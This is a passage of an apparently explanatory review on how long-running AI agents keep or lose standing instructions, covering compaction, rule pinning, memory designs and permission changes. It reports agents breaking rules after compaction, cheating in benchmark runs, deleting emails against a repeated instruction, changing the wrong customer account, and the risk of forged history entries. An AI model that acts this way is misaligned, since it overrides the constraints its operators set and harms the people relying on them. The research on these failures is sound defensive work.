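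Salle and colleagues caution that lost rules can't explain why cheating started in their runs, because it began before the first compaction. Their counts support this for Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of the 12 runs where it cheated, but not for the two GPT models, where this happened in only 1 of 21 runs. Most of the GPT models' violations came after a summary that left out the broken rule. But these models' summaries left out most rules most of the time, so we would expect this pattern even if the omissions had no effect.

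The researchers therefore looked at runs with no violation before the first compaction and compared the rules a summary had left out with those it had kept. Before the next compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the omitted rules and 0.3% of the kept ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is compatible with Chen's 38% and 0%, because Chen's agents always got a request that tested the rule soon after compaction, while an agent rebuilding a program might go for hours without any reason to use the internet. Losing a rule does no harm until the agent reaches a step where the rule would have applied. On the office move, the agent could compare quotes and draw up floor plans for weeks without the head of operations' instruction, and nobody would notice it was missing until the agent contacted a supplier.

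### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and found that the next summary still conveyed 81% of them. A second, stricter model put the figure at about 75%. Both figures are far above the 17% that Wang and colleagues report.

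The studies count different things. Wang and colleagues define a standing instruction as something separate from the task, so that removing it leaves the goal intact. The 269 constraints include requirements for the product itself, such as a button the user wanted, and these seldom disappear because the agent needs them to do the work. The three largest losses and survivals by type make the difference clear:

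| Type of constraint in the coding sessions | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions (what to leave alone) | 36.8% |

The last two types are closest to what Wang and colleagues studied, and about 64% of them survived. The 17% average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, and both lost nearly every instruction. Without them, the average is 23%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 64%.

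Some of the remaining gap comes from how the rules entered the conversation. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions unrelated to the surrounding work, always at the start, where they are most likely to be lost. Each of their chat contexts joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably assume that a request from the first had already been dealt with. In the real sessions, people gave instructions about their own project at the point where they mattered.

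But this can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, leaving them in place in the records of agents working on those issues. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of them. The summarisers were mostly small open-weight models, whereas the summaries in the coding sessions came from Claude Code. The choice of model can make a large difference. In the ProgramBench results, with the same rules and the same prompt, Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. Neither study ran the other's summarisers on its own conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gap each factor explains.

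None of the three studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well write better summaries, so neither percentage should be applied directly to the best current agents. Still, losing even a third of process instructions in one compaction would be serious for an agent that goes through dozens.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is for the summary prompt to ask the model to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every standing instruction, with its conditions and details. In the chats, the share of instructions that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, so most were still lost.

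A more reliable approach is to keep the rules away from the summariser. In what Chen calls constraint pinning, the harness stores the exact wording of each rule separately, puts it back into the context after every compaction, and checks that it is there. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, and violations fell to 0% in all seven models. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted context.

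Waites pins whole documents, and the user or the agent can unpin any they no longer need. Placing the pinned documents at the start of the context can also save money, because the harness can reuse them as cached input.

Pinning keeps the rule in the context, but the model still has to follow it. Chen's agents did so every time, whereas the agent in the inbox experiment still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was repeated. Chen's agents took a single action after compaction, while the inbox agent worked through hundreds of emails after a single reminder, sometimes with a summary that had changed the task. The inbox experiment is closer to a long job, so Chen's 0% violation rate may be optimistic for such jobs. Pinning also doesn't establish whether a later message that claims to cancel the rule comes from someone with the authority to do so.

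Some harnesses, such as Microsoft's agent software, already leave the system message out of compaction. The system message contains the instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts. Chen gave the same rules through different channels and found no increase in violations when they were in a protected system message. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in a memory entry and 33 for rules in a tool's output. System messages therefore suit rules that the operator knows in advance. But the head of operations gave her instruction while the move was under way, and she may have no access to the system message.

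The harness could instead keep everything the user writes. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, said that compaction kept all user messages word for word. The current guide says only that the compacted context can include items from the earlier one. Keeping every message would use up space on a job where people write a lot, and it wouldn't preserve instructions that reach the agent in an email or a document.

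Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to pick out the rules to pin. It reads each user message as it arrives and looks for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even if the user had moved on to something else. It writes each one as a single sentence and adds it to a list, which the harness attaches after the summary. The model kept 95.1% of the instructions in the research conversations, 93.7% in the tool-use conversations and 90.3% in the chats. Compliance, measured with two-option questions, rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

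These figures probably overstate how well the extractor would do in practice. In the study's standard set-up, every instruction began with "For the rest of this session", which marks it clearly as a lasting rule. People seldom write like that. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" concerned one inbox, and the extractor is prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task. The extractor also did worst on rules about what the agent may do, which are often the most important, and missed about 12% of them.

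In the office move, the extractor could also miss an instruction that arrives in an email the agent opens with a tool, because it reads only what the user writes to the agent. It avoids adding the same rule twice, but Wang and colleagues don't describe any way for it to remove one. If it picked up both spending caps, the list would contain £45,000 and £60,000 with nothing to show which applies.

As Chen acknowledges, pinning and extraction are also limited to rules that someone can quote. The harness can store the head of operations' message of 3 March word for word. But suppose she sends back two drafts in April because they mention the moving date. A careful assistant would conclude that she doesn't want suppliers to know the date yet. She never wrote that rule down, so the harness has no sentence to pin, and a summary that records only "two drafts revised" would lose it.

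## Would an unlimited context that the model reads perfectly be enough?

Context windows fill up, and models overlook things in them. Suppose engineers removed both faults. The agent on the office move would then keep the original wording of every message, document and tool result it has received, and the model would never miss a passage that matters. The harness would never have to summarise anything, so the head of operations' instruction could not be lost in a summary. Would the agent know whether it may place the order on 12 May?

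*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) argues that no model, however capable, can make up for information that the harness fails to pass on. It is a position paper without experiments, but other researchers have tested some of the same points.

### Two histories behind one instruction

Shen imagines an agent that has an instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. In one history, the approval is still current. In the other, someone withdrew it after the agent's last session. The harness has kept the instruction, but not its date, its source or any sign that the approval has changed. The argument then goes as follows:

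1. The model receives the same text in both histories.
2. What the model does depends only on the text it receives.
3. It should send the email if the approval is current and hold it back if someone has withdrawn the approval.
4. The model therefore does the same thing in both histories, and is wrong in at least one.

Choosing at random doesn't help. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that goes ahead with probability *p*. It is right with probability *p* when it has permission and 1 − *p* when it doesn't. If the two situations are equally likely, it is right half the time, whatever *p* is.

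The idea is older than language models. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves that if a condition must hold whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that the condition holds when it acts. An agent "knows" something here if it is true in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same information. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine can't reach the bank, it turns Alice away, although she has plenty of money. The machine would have the same information if her account were empty, so if it paid her now, it would also pay her in that case and break the rule.

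In Shen's example, the agent is instructed to confirm approval, so it can ask "Is this still approved?" in both histories and be right both times. The conclusion holds only if the agent has to decide whether to send from the text it already has.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this solution a standard. An agent should look something up if a lookup can settle it, and ask the user if none can. They also prove that if every lookup open to the agent gives the same results in two situations, the agent is equally likely to act in both until it asks someone. But if it asked the head of operations before every step, she would gain little by having it arrange the move. If the agent knows when she gave an approval and whether it still stands, it can ask only in doubtful cases.

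### What a complete transcript settles

One could reply that the two histories look alike only because the harness discarded the message that withdrew the approval. A complete transcript would contain that message, and a model that read the transcript perfectly would find it. If so, Shen has described a fault in one kind of harness, and an unlimited context would fix it.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this reply in *ResidualAuth*. They wrote pairs of cases in which one party passes a permission on to another. For example, a company lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 extends the permission to Agent 2. In one version, the company also gives Agent 2 permission directly. Both versions allow the same exports at first. But after the company withdraws Agent 1's permission, Agent 2 can still export data only in the version where the company also gave it permission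 directly.

GPT-5.6 answered both halves correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it read the full history, and in none when Choi and colleagues gave it a short extract that was identical for both halves. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in 32 cases about permission to publish a file. Their agents succeeded in every case when they had the facts about permissions, and in none when they didn't.

So the reply succeeds when the agent received a message stating the change. If the finance director emailed the agent on 2 May to raise the cap to £60,000, both caps are in the transcript with their dates, and a perfect reader will apply the later one. But a company can't count on the transcript containing every change of permission, as Choi and colleagues' histories did, or on the system having verified who made each change, as they assumed.

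### What it leaves open

Suppose the finance director raises the cap by email and later tells the head of operations, in a corridor, that it is back to £45,000. Nobody tells the agent. Its transcript contains everything it received, but not the corridor conversation.

Moses shows that an agent can sometimes infer something from hearing no news. In one of his examples, an agent has to find the largest number in a network and knows how long a message can take to arrive. Once that time has passed, it can conclude that no larger number exists. If the company sent every budget change to the agent within a day, the agent could likewise conclude after a day without news that the cap still stood. Without such a practice, it could not infer from silence whether the cap had changed.

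The agent could also check the cap before ordering, but it may see no reason to. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to do things such as cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations were under that name. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted when the search showed one match but listed a total of two. When it showed one match with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

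In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, the lookup tool sometimes returned the wrong customer first. Two of the newest models then changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. A different tool, which returned no account until the customer's street matched one, prevented every wrong change by 13 earlier models. With it, they completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

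The transcript may also contain a message from someone whose identity the agent can't check. An email that appears to come from the finance director has the same wording whether or not the director wrote it, so Shen's argument applies even though the model has read every word. *PROVISO* (2026) points out that a model bases its next action on everything in its history, regardless of the source. *History Anchors* (2026) adds that when several models share a log, a different model may have written the earlier entries, or an attacker may have forged them. A perfect reader might notice a clumsy forgery, but to detect a skillful one, the system needs evidence from outside the text, such as a login or a digital signature.

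An instruction can be ambiguous even when the agent knows who gave it, as with the head of operations' rule about approving "the draft". If she later wrote "Fine, and show me the next one too", a good reader would infer that each draft needs its own approval. But she may have been thinking only of a letter of enquiry and never considered orders. Then even a perfect record of her intentions wouldn't contain the answer, and she has to decide now.

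Zhao and colleagues cite a principle of American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The agent therefore has to ask a question whose answer will show which interpretation is meant. In the simulated shop, the two newest models made 14 changes to an account after questioning whether it was the right one. None followed an answer that identified the account, and ten followed an answer that couldn't identify it. In the office move, an agent that asks "Is the draft approved?" might get a "yes" and learn nothing about the order.

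Another difficulty arises when several agents work on the same job. Suppose one agent reads the approval at 10:00, the head of operations withdraws it at 10:03 in a message to another agent, and the first agent sends the email at 10:05. Combining their transcripts would help, but Li and colleagues note that information that was sufficient when an agent made its decision can be out of date when the action takes effect. The system therefore has to check again when it acts.

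Agents can also lose information when they pass work to one another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that ordinary interfaces pass on a decision without the uncertainty behind it, so the next agent can't tell a guess from a well-founded choice.

### When a new model reads the old records

During a job that lasts for months, a company may replace the model but keep the harness and its records. Shen uses the term "interface volatility" for the problem this can cause, which is that the new model may give the same stored words a different weight. It might treat "check with me first" as a strict condition rather than a preference, as the old model did, or trust a stored note over a tool's result when the old model did the opposite. Perfect reading wouldn't prevent this, because both models would find the same text.

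Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a mild case in which the outdated assumption was in the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless.

An experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to Shen's concern. They gave two models the same facts about permissions in two formats, and counted how often each proposed to publish a file without permission:

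| Model | Raw receipts | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

If a company using structured records switched from DeepSeek to GPT-5.4 Nano, improper proposals would rise from zero to six, even with the same records. The sample is tiny, though, and DeepSeek's result is less impressive than it looks because the model gave no clear decision in seven of its eight cases.

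Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, ran a larger test with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model wrote notes on 48 invented histories, and then both answered questions from both sets of notes. These are the percentages they got right:

| Notes written by | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

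Goyal and Ray stress that Qwen scored 13 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own. But the rows show the effect of replacing the model while keeping the same notes, and there the scores differ by only 3.7 and 0.3 points. Which model wrote the notes mattered much more than which model read them. Qwen scored 91% with the full histories and Llama only 71%, so replacing Llama with Qwen should have helped, but with Llama's notes Qwen did slightly worse than Llama.

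About 80% of the accuracy lost by using notes came from the models leaving out or damaging facts as they wrote, so most of this loss would disappear if the agent kept everything. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered no accuracy. But the questions covered only facts, so the study can't show whether a new model would follow an old rule as strictly as its predecessor did. Li and colleagues' small experiment is better evidence on that point.

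### Knowing, doing and deciding

Shen proposes a property called agent epistemic integrity to address these problems. A system has it if its picture of the world, of its past actions and of its intentions stays coherent, open to inspection and correctable enough for what the system does. An agent can lack it and still get the right result, for example by relying on an old approval that happens to be valid.

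Shen divides the work into three areas. Knowing covers what the agent takes to be true, doing covers what it can do and has already done, and deciding covers which goals it should still pursue. In a short session, the agent can usually assume that its facts are fresh, that it can safely repeat a step and that its goal still stands. None of these assumptions is safe over ten weeks, so Shen proposes a contract between the harness and the model:

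| Area | The harness supplies | The model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Each belief with its source, date, scope and confidence, and whether anything has superseded it | A conclusion with its sources, how uncertain it is, and whether to refresh the information |
| Doing | The available tools and their condition, the side effects so far, and whether a retry is safe | The purpose of the action, the tool chosen, what would count as success, and the type of any failure |
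| Deciding | Each goal with its owner, constraints, conditions of validity and history of changes | Whether to continue, revise or escalate, and what it intends to do next |

Suppose the agent orders from supplier A but the confirmation never arrives. Under the contract, the harness records that retrying could create a duplicate order, and the model has already specified what would count as success. A replacement model can then see what the previous model was trying to do and check with the supplier before retrying. The contract also defines which source takes priority when sources conflict, such as a stored note and a tool's result.

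Shen claims that without such metadata (information about where a record came from and whether it is still valid), no long-running system can maintain epistemic integrity. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that a full history can serve the same purpose. Shen could answer that the dates and names in a transcript are themselves metadata, but then the claim is only that the information must reach the model in some form. A separate field that marks a record as superseded makes a change easier to notice, but someone still has to fill it in. If nobody reports the conversation in the corridor, the harness will keep listing £60,000 as the current cap.

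Shen also proposes five measures for testing long-running agents:

- **Epistemic drift rate** is the share of beliefs whose validity the model gets wrong after a gap, a change in the world or a change of model.
- **Resumption fidelity** is how well an agent recognises, after an interruption, what it has done, what remains and what it can safely repeat.
- **Replanning quality** is whether a revised plan respects the existing constraints, the new facts and the effects of earlier actions.
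- **Goal drift detection** is how many invalid goals the agent catches, and how often it is right when it calls a goal invalid.
- **Handoff fidelity** is how much of the metadata survives when work passes to another session, agent or model.

Shen hasn't tried these measures on any system. The drift rate would be the hardest to use outside a simulation, because the tester has to know which beliefs are still valid. In the office move example, the tester would have to know about the corridor.

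### Information, inference and rules

Even with an unlimited context, the agent might need more information, better inference or a rule from the company. It needs more information when a fact has never reached it, as with the conversation in the corridor, a withdrawal sent to another agent, or proof that an email came from the finance director. A better model may be quicker to suspect that something is missing, but it still has to look for the information or ask for it.

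Better inference helps when the facts are in the transcript and the agent only has to draw the conclusion. For example, the agent can work out that a quote from March, valid for 30 days, has expired by 12 May, or notice that both drafts the head of operations sent back in April mentioned the moving date.

When there is no answer to find or infer, the company has to set a rule. It must decide whether approval of a letter also covers an order, who may raise the cap, which source takes priority when sources conflict, and whether the agent may assume that nothing has changed if it hears nothing. Zhu and Cai observe that a model can reason well and still have no authority to act. For example, correctly predicting that the finance director would agree to £60,000 does not give the agent the director's approval.

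## What can external memory keep, and what does it leave out?

External memory can keep almost anything that someone can write down, from the full text of an email to a lesson the agent has drawn from a mistake. The main designs differ in how they store an item, how the agent finds it again, and what happens to the old version when the item changes. When the agent handling the office move starts a new session on 12 May, its memory might return only the spending cap, or also who set it and when.

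### Files and progress notes

The simplest design is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets Claude view, create, rename and delete files, insert lines, and replace text. The harness carries out these operations, so the developer decides where to keep the files. Anthropic also adds an instruction to the system message that tells Claude to check its memory folder before doing anything else and to assume its context could be reset at any moment.

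For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading these files and updates the log before it ends. The agent should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end. Otherwise a later session might rely on a log entry for code that never worked.

A note helps only if the agent reads it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that Claude Code loads the file CLAUDE.md at the start and searches for other files when it needs them. The agent therefore sees a rule in CLAUDE.md from the first step, but it may miss a rule in another file because it never opens that file.

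People write the instructions in CLAUDE.md, but Claude Code can also keep its own notes. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that mixing the two can give an agent's observation more authority than it should have. For example, if the agent guesses that small orders don't need approval and writes this next to an instruction from the head of operations, a later session could treat both as rules.

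OpenAI's Conversations API, which AAIF also describes, stores the messages and tool results themselves so an application can resume a conversation later. If someone reverses a decision, both versions stay in the transcript, and the model has to work out which one applies.

### Paging and similarity search

MemGPT, a system that Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves text between the context window and external storage, an idea borrowed from the way operating systems move data between fast memory and disk. When the window is nearly full, the model gets a warning and can save important information before the harness removes older messages. The model can search for those messages later. It can also edit a short block of key facts that always stays in the context, though each edit replaces what was there before. OpenAI's Codex works similarly when it keeps notes and searches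 earlier context windows.

Many systems search by similarity instead of by exact words. They split documents into passages, and a model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the query in the same way and returns the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

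cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. If the agent searches for "spending cap for the move", the finance director's message and the colleague's message should both score highly. The formula doesn't represent which message is newer or who had the authority to set the cap. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which standard retrieval returned outdated facts 15% to 40% of the time when the knowledge kept changing.

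Developers can label each passage with details such as its date, owner or status, and the system can use these labels to filter out old material. To change a passage, the system replaces it and computes a new embedding. Removing a passage completely is harder, because deleting it from the index leaves any copies in summaries or other stored text.

### Extracted facts and dated graphs

Mem0 stores short facts instead of whole passages. In its original 2025 design, a model picks out facts from a conversation and compares each with similar facts already stored. The model then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or changes nothing. The system again searches by similarity when it retrieves facts.

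This saves space, but later sessions depend on which details the model kept. In AAIF's example, a user chooses the programming language Python for one prototype, which doesn't mean the user always prefers it. Similarly, a model could store the finance director's message as "spending cap: £45,000" and omit that the cap covers only the move.

Zep, a memory service built on the open-source software Graphiti, stores facts as links in a graph. One link might connect the office move to its spending cap and record the dates when that was true. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system keeps the old link but marks it as no longer valid. The agent can then look up facts for the present or for an earlier date.

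This works only for the parts of the graph that keep a history. AAIF mentions a Graphiti user's January 2026 report that the software kept old versions of links but could overwrite the attributes of the things they connect. If the system had stored the cap as an attribute of the office move, it could have lost the £45,000 figure.

Ding and colleagues describe a similar system, Engram, in more detail. It saves each message in full and later extracts facts from it. Each fact has two dates, one for when it became true and one for when the system recorded it. If the finance director raised the cap on 2 May and the agent heard about it on 12 May, Engram could store both dates. When a newer fact replaces an older one, Engram keeps the older fact and links it to the newer one.

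### The spending cap on 12 May

Suppose the agent keeps the cap in a text file. In March it writes "Spending cap: £45,000". On 12 May it reads the colleague's message and has to decide whether to change the line. A system like Engram would instead extract a new fact from the message and, because it conflicts with the old one, mark the old one as no longer valid. The two designs would return the following:

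| What the agent looks up | Text file | Graph of dated facts |
|---|---|---|
| The cap before the colleague's message | £45,000 | £45,000, with a link to the finance director's message |
| The cap after the message | £60,000 if the agent edited the line, otherwise £45,000 | £60,000, with a link to the colleague's message |
| The cap on 1 April | Not in the file if the agent edited the line | £45,000 |

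The graph gives the agent more information, because the agent can follow the link and see that the new figure came from a colleague. But that figure has already replaced the finance director's cap in the graph, with no check on whether the colleague was allowed to change it. Ding and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of such graphs, which don't specify who may rewrite a fact.

A careful agent could leave the £45,000 line in the text file alone and add the note "Colleague reports £60,000 on 12 May, not confirmed by finance." If an agent overwrote the old figure instead, the next session would find £60,000 with no sign that it had ever been different.

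A version history reduces this risk. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted service in which every change to a file creates a version that nobody can edit, although a developer can remove sensitive content from it. To undo a change, the developer copies the earlier text back. Old versions may disappear after 30 days, but the service always keeps the most recent versions of any file that still exists. If the agent updated the file containing the cap every day, the March version could be gone by May.

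The history also records who made each change. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, when an agent makes an edit, the service records the agent's session. The entry for the 12 May edit would therefore identify that session, not the colleague. The finance director's name would appear only if the agent had written it in the file.

Anthropic also lets developers give an agent read-only access to some files. Storing the cap in one of these files would keep it at £45,000 until a person changed it. This would protect the cap better than the ordinary text file or the graph, provided whoever edits the file has the finance director's approval.

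### Reusable task objects

Much of what an agent has done is already visible in the documents it has produced. An agent that has filled in a spreadsheet of desks and rooms can open the spreadsheet and doesn't need an account of every edit. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (Lu, McAuley and Zhang, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. The system keeps a record of each reusable result, which may be a file, a finding with its sources, or the state of an application, such as a half-completed form.

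One component, the Tracker, watches the agent's work and identifies results ready for reuse. Another, the Grounder, checks the relevant conditions where it can, such as whether a file still exists. A Compiler then writes or revises the records and updates a separate text containing the current goals, constraints and unfinished work. If the update passes some consistency checks, the harness removes the older messages from the context but keeps them in a log. A revised record gets a new version under the same identity, and unchanged records stay as they are.

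Lu and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer tasks. The system raised the average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, from 43.9% to 49.7% and cut the cost per task from $36.83 to $23.62. On 100 questions that required searching through many documents, it raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 56.

On 40 of the computer tasks, the agent scored 50.3% with no special treatment of its context, 44.9% with ordinary summaries and 55.9% with CarryOn. The gain was in partial credit, since the agent fully completed nine tasks both with and without CarryOn.

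In the office move, CarryOn would be better suited to keeping the spreadsheet than the spending cap. The cap is a constraint, so it would go into the text that the Compiler revises each time, and it could drop out of that text as it can from a summary. The system's checks also cover only whether an update is consistent with its evidence, not whether the agent has done the task correctly.

### Learning in the model's weights

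A developer can also store what an agent learns in the model itself by training the model on the agent's experience. Ding and colleagues describe systems that store this learning in small add-on sets of weights and leave the original model unchanged. TMEM updates such an add-on while the agent works. PEAM uses separate add-ons for different categories of skill and trains them on approaches that have already succeeded.

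The training affects the agent's answers directly, so the agent doesn't have to look anything up, which saves space in the context. But the memory has no entry that a person can open, correct or delete. If the developer trained the model on the £45,000 cap, the figure would be spread across many weights, with nothing to show that it came from the finance director. More training could teach the model the £60,000 figure, but might not remove every effect of the old one. The developer could discard the whole add-on, but would lose everything else stored in it.

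Changing a model's weights can also damage its other knowledge. Ding and colleagues cite research in which editing many facts in a model's weights made it forget others, first gradually and then suddenly. In another study they cite, external memory outperformed weight updates, and the forgetting caused by those updates got worse as the interaction went on. Training may still be a good way to teach a general skill, such as comparing quotes, but a spending cap that may change next week should be stored where people can edit it.

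### Recall tests

Developers often test memory systems on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations, both from 2024. LoCoMo's questions are about conversations between two speakers over many sessions, and some require combining information from several sessions or working out when something happened. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. It also tests whether the system uses the latest version of a fact that has changed, and whether it declines to answer when the chats don't contain the answer.

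A higher score on either test doesn't necessarily mean better memory, because a stronger model can get more correct answers from the same stored facts.

More importantly, a system could answer every question correctly and still handle the spending cap badly. A LoCoMo-style question might be "What cap did the finance director set in March?" The answer is £45,000, whether or not that cap still applies in May. The LongMemEval questions about changed facts come closer to testing this, but in them users are talking about their own lives, so the latest statement is the right one. A system that always preferred the latest statement would do well on those questions, but in the office move it would accept the colleague's £60,000.

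AAIF makes the same point about project decisions, where a recent guess shouldn't override an older, approved decision. Newer tests such as Memora and STALE check whether systems rely on outdated memories. But a memory can be current without having authority, and testing for authority would require messages from several people with different decision-making powers.

Good recall doesn't guarantee good actions. WorldMemArena, a test that Ding and colleagues discuss, scores storage, retrieval and use separately. In its results, better storage didn't improve task performance.

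### When a simple baseline does better

An agent with a memory system should at least outperform the same agent without one. It should also be compared with an agent that keeps its whole history in context, when that history fits. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons.

Each of the six tasks is a series of related problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It earns a higher reward for using fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering what it has learned about the database. Halfway through, the tables change and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

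The researchers ran each system with and without its history. They define gain as the improvement that the history brings, divided by the largest improvement possible. If a system scored 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, its gain would be 15/60, or 25%. They also report a reward score that measures every system against GPT-5.4 without any history. These are the results for systems using GPT-5.4, with 95% confidence intervals:

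| System | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| ACE, a "playbook" updated after each problem | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is a reasonable reading of the notepad and ACE results, but not of Mem0's. Mem0's gain was practically the same as the whole history's, and the difference in reward could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad also did better than the other systems on the first problem after a change of conditions, when the agent had to apply what it had learned earlier. The notes may have preserved useful general points that the model used less when they were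 part of a long history.

The tasks are also much shorter than the office move. Each consists of tens of problems, while the full record of the move could reach 140 million tokens, far too many for any current context window. For a job of that length, a more realistic baseline is a searchable store of the original records. Ding and colleagues cite a cost study that compared this kind of plain retrieval with products including Mem0 and Graphiti. Retrieval matched the best accuracy, and the most expensive product cost 8.4 times as much.

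Memory can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied systems that rewrite their experience as general lessons. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 33 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory at least once in ten attempts. The model then built a memory from such puzzles, with access to the correct solutions. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

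The first figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. This doesn't affect the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%. On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, the model kept its perfect score when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, but solved only about half when it updated them after each puzzle. The solutions were the same both times, so the repeated rewriting caused the lower score.

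Zhang and colleagues identify several reasons for this. The model groups together puzzles that need different methods, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or bases a rule on too few cases. In the office move, dropping a condition could easily turn "get approval before sending anything to outside suppliers" into "get approval before sending anything", and the agent would start asking for approval to send every internal email.

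The researchers also let newer models manage their own memory, with full control over what to keep, revise or delete. The table gives their accuracy on puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Some of the decline is likely due to chance, because it is measured from each model's highest score. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek finished ten percentage points below their scores without memory. Claude finished eight points above its score without memory, so the decline doesn't always cancel out the benefit.

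Keeping the original records helps. Agents that could keep full examples, delete them or turn them into lessons mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. Agents that could only keep or delete examples did as well as those with all three options. These experiments used puzzles and short simulated tasks, so they don't show how fast a record of instructions would deteriorate. But they give a developer good reason to keep the finance director's original message, even if the agent also has a summary.

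Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a similar way of rewriting memory called "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and reorganises stored memories. A person can review the changes before they take effect. According to Anthropic's guide, the results go into a new store and the original stays intact. The guide suggests archiving or deleting the original after the switch. Given what Zhang and colleagues found, archiving is the better choice.

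### What the designs record

The table compares what each design records without extra effort by the agent or the developer. Validity is the period or conditions in which an item holds, and the owner is the person with authority to change it. A person or agent can write all of this in a text file or add it as labels, but the system then depends on them to do it every time. Even a graph that records almost everything else about the £60,000 cap has no standard place to record that the finance director owns it.

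| Design | Source | Date | Validity | Owner | Supersession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text files | Only if written in the text | Only if written in the text | Only if written in the text | Only if written in the text | No, an edit replaces the old text |
| Anthropic's hosted files | Who or which session made the edit | Date of each change | Only if written in the text | Access limits for a whole store | Earlier versions, for a limited time |
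| Paging (MemGPT) | Original messages in storage | Date of each message | No | No | No, an edit replaces the old key facts |
| Similarity search | Document the passage came from | Only with added labels | Only with added labels | Only with added labels | Only with added labels |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | User or session the fact belongs to | When the system stored it | No | No | An update can replace the old fact |
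| Dated graph (Engram) | Original message | When true and when recorded | Start and end dates | No | Chain from old fact to new |
| Task objects (CarryOn) | Supporting evidence | Order of versions | Conditions for reuse | No | New version under the same identity |
| Model weights | No | No | No | No | No |

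## How can a system tell which commitments still bind it?

A system can tell which commitments still bind it if it records each one and knows what kinds of event end a commitment. The head of operations' message of 3 March doesn't show whether she has since approved a draft, withdrawn the rule or left the company. Philosophers and computer scientists were studying what ends a commitment decades before language models existed. They began with an agent's own plans and later turned to what one agent owes another.

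### When an agent may drop its own plans

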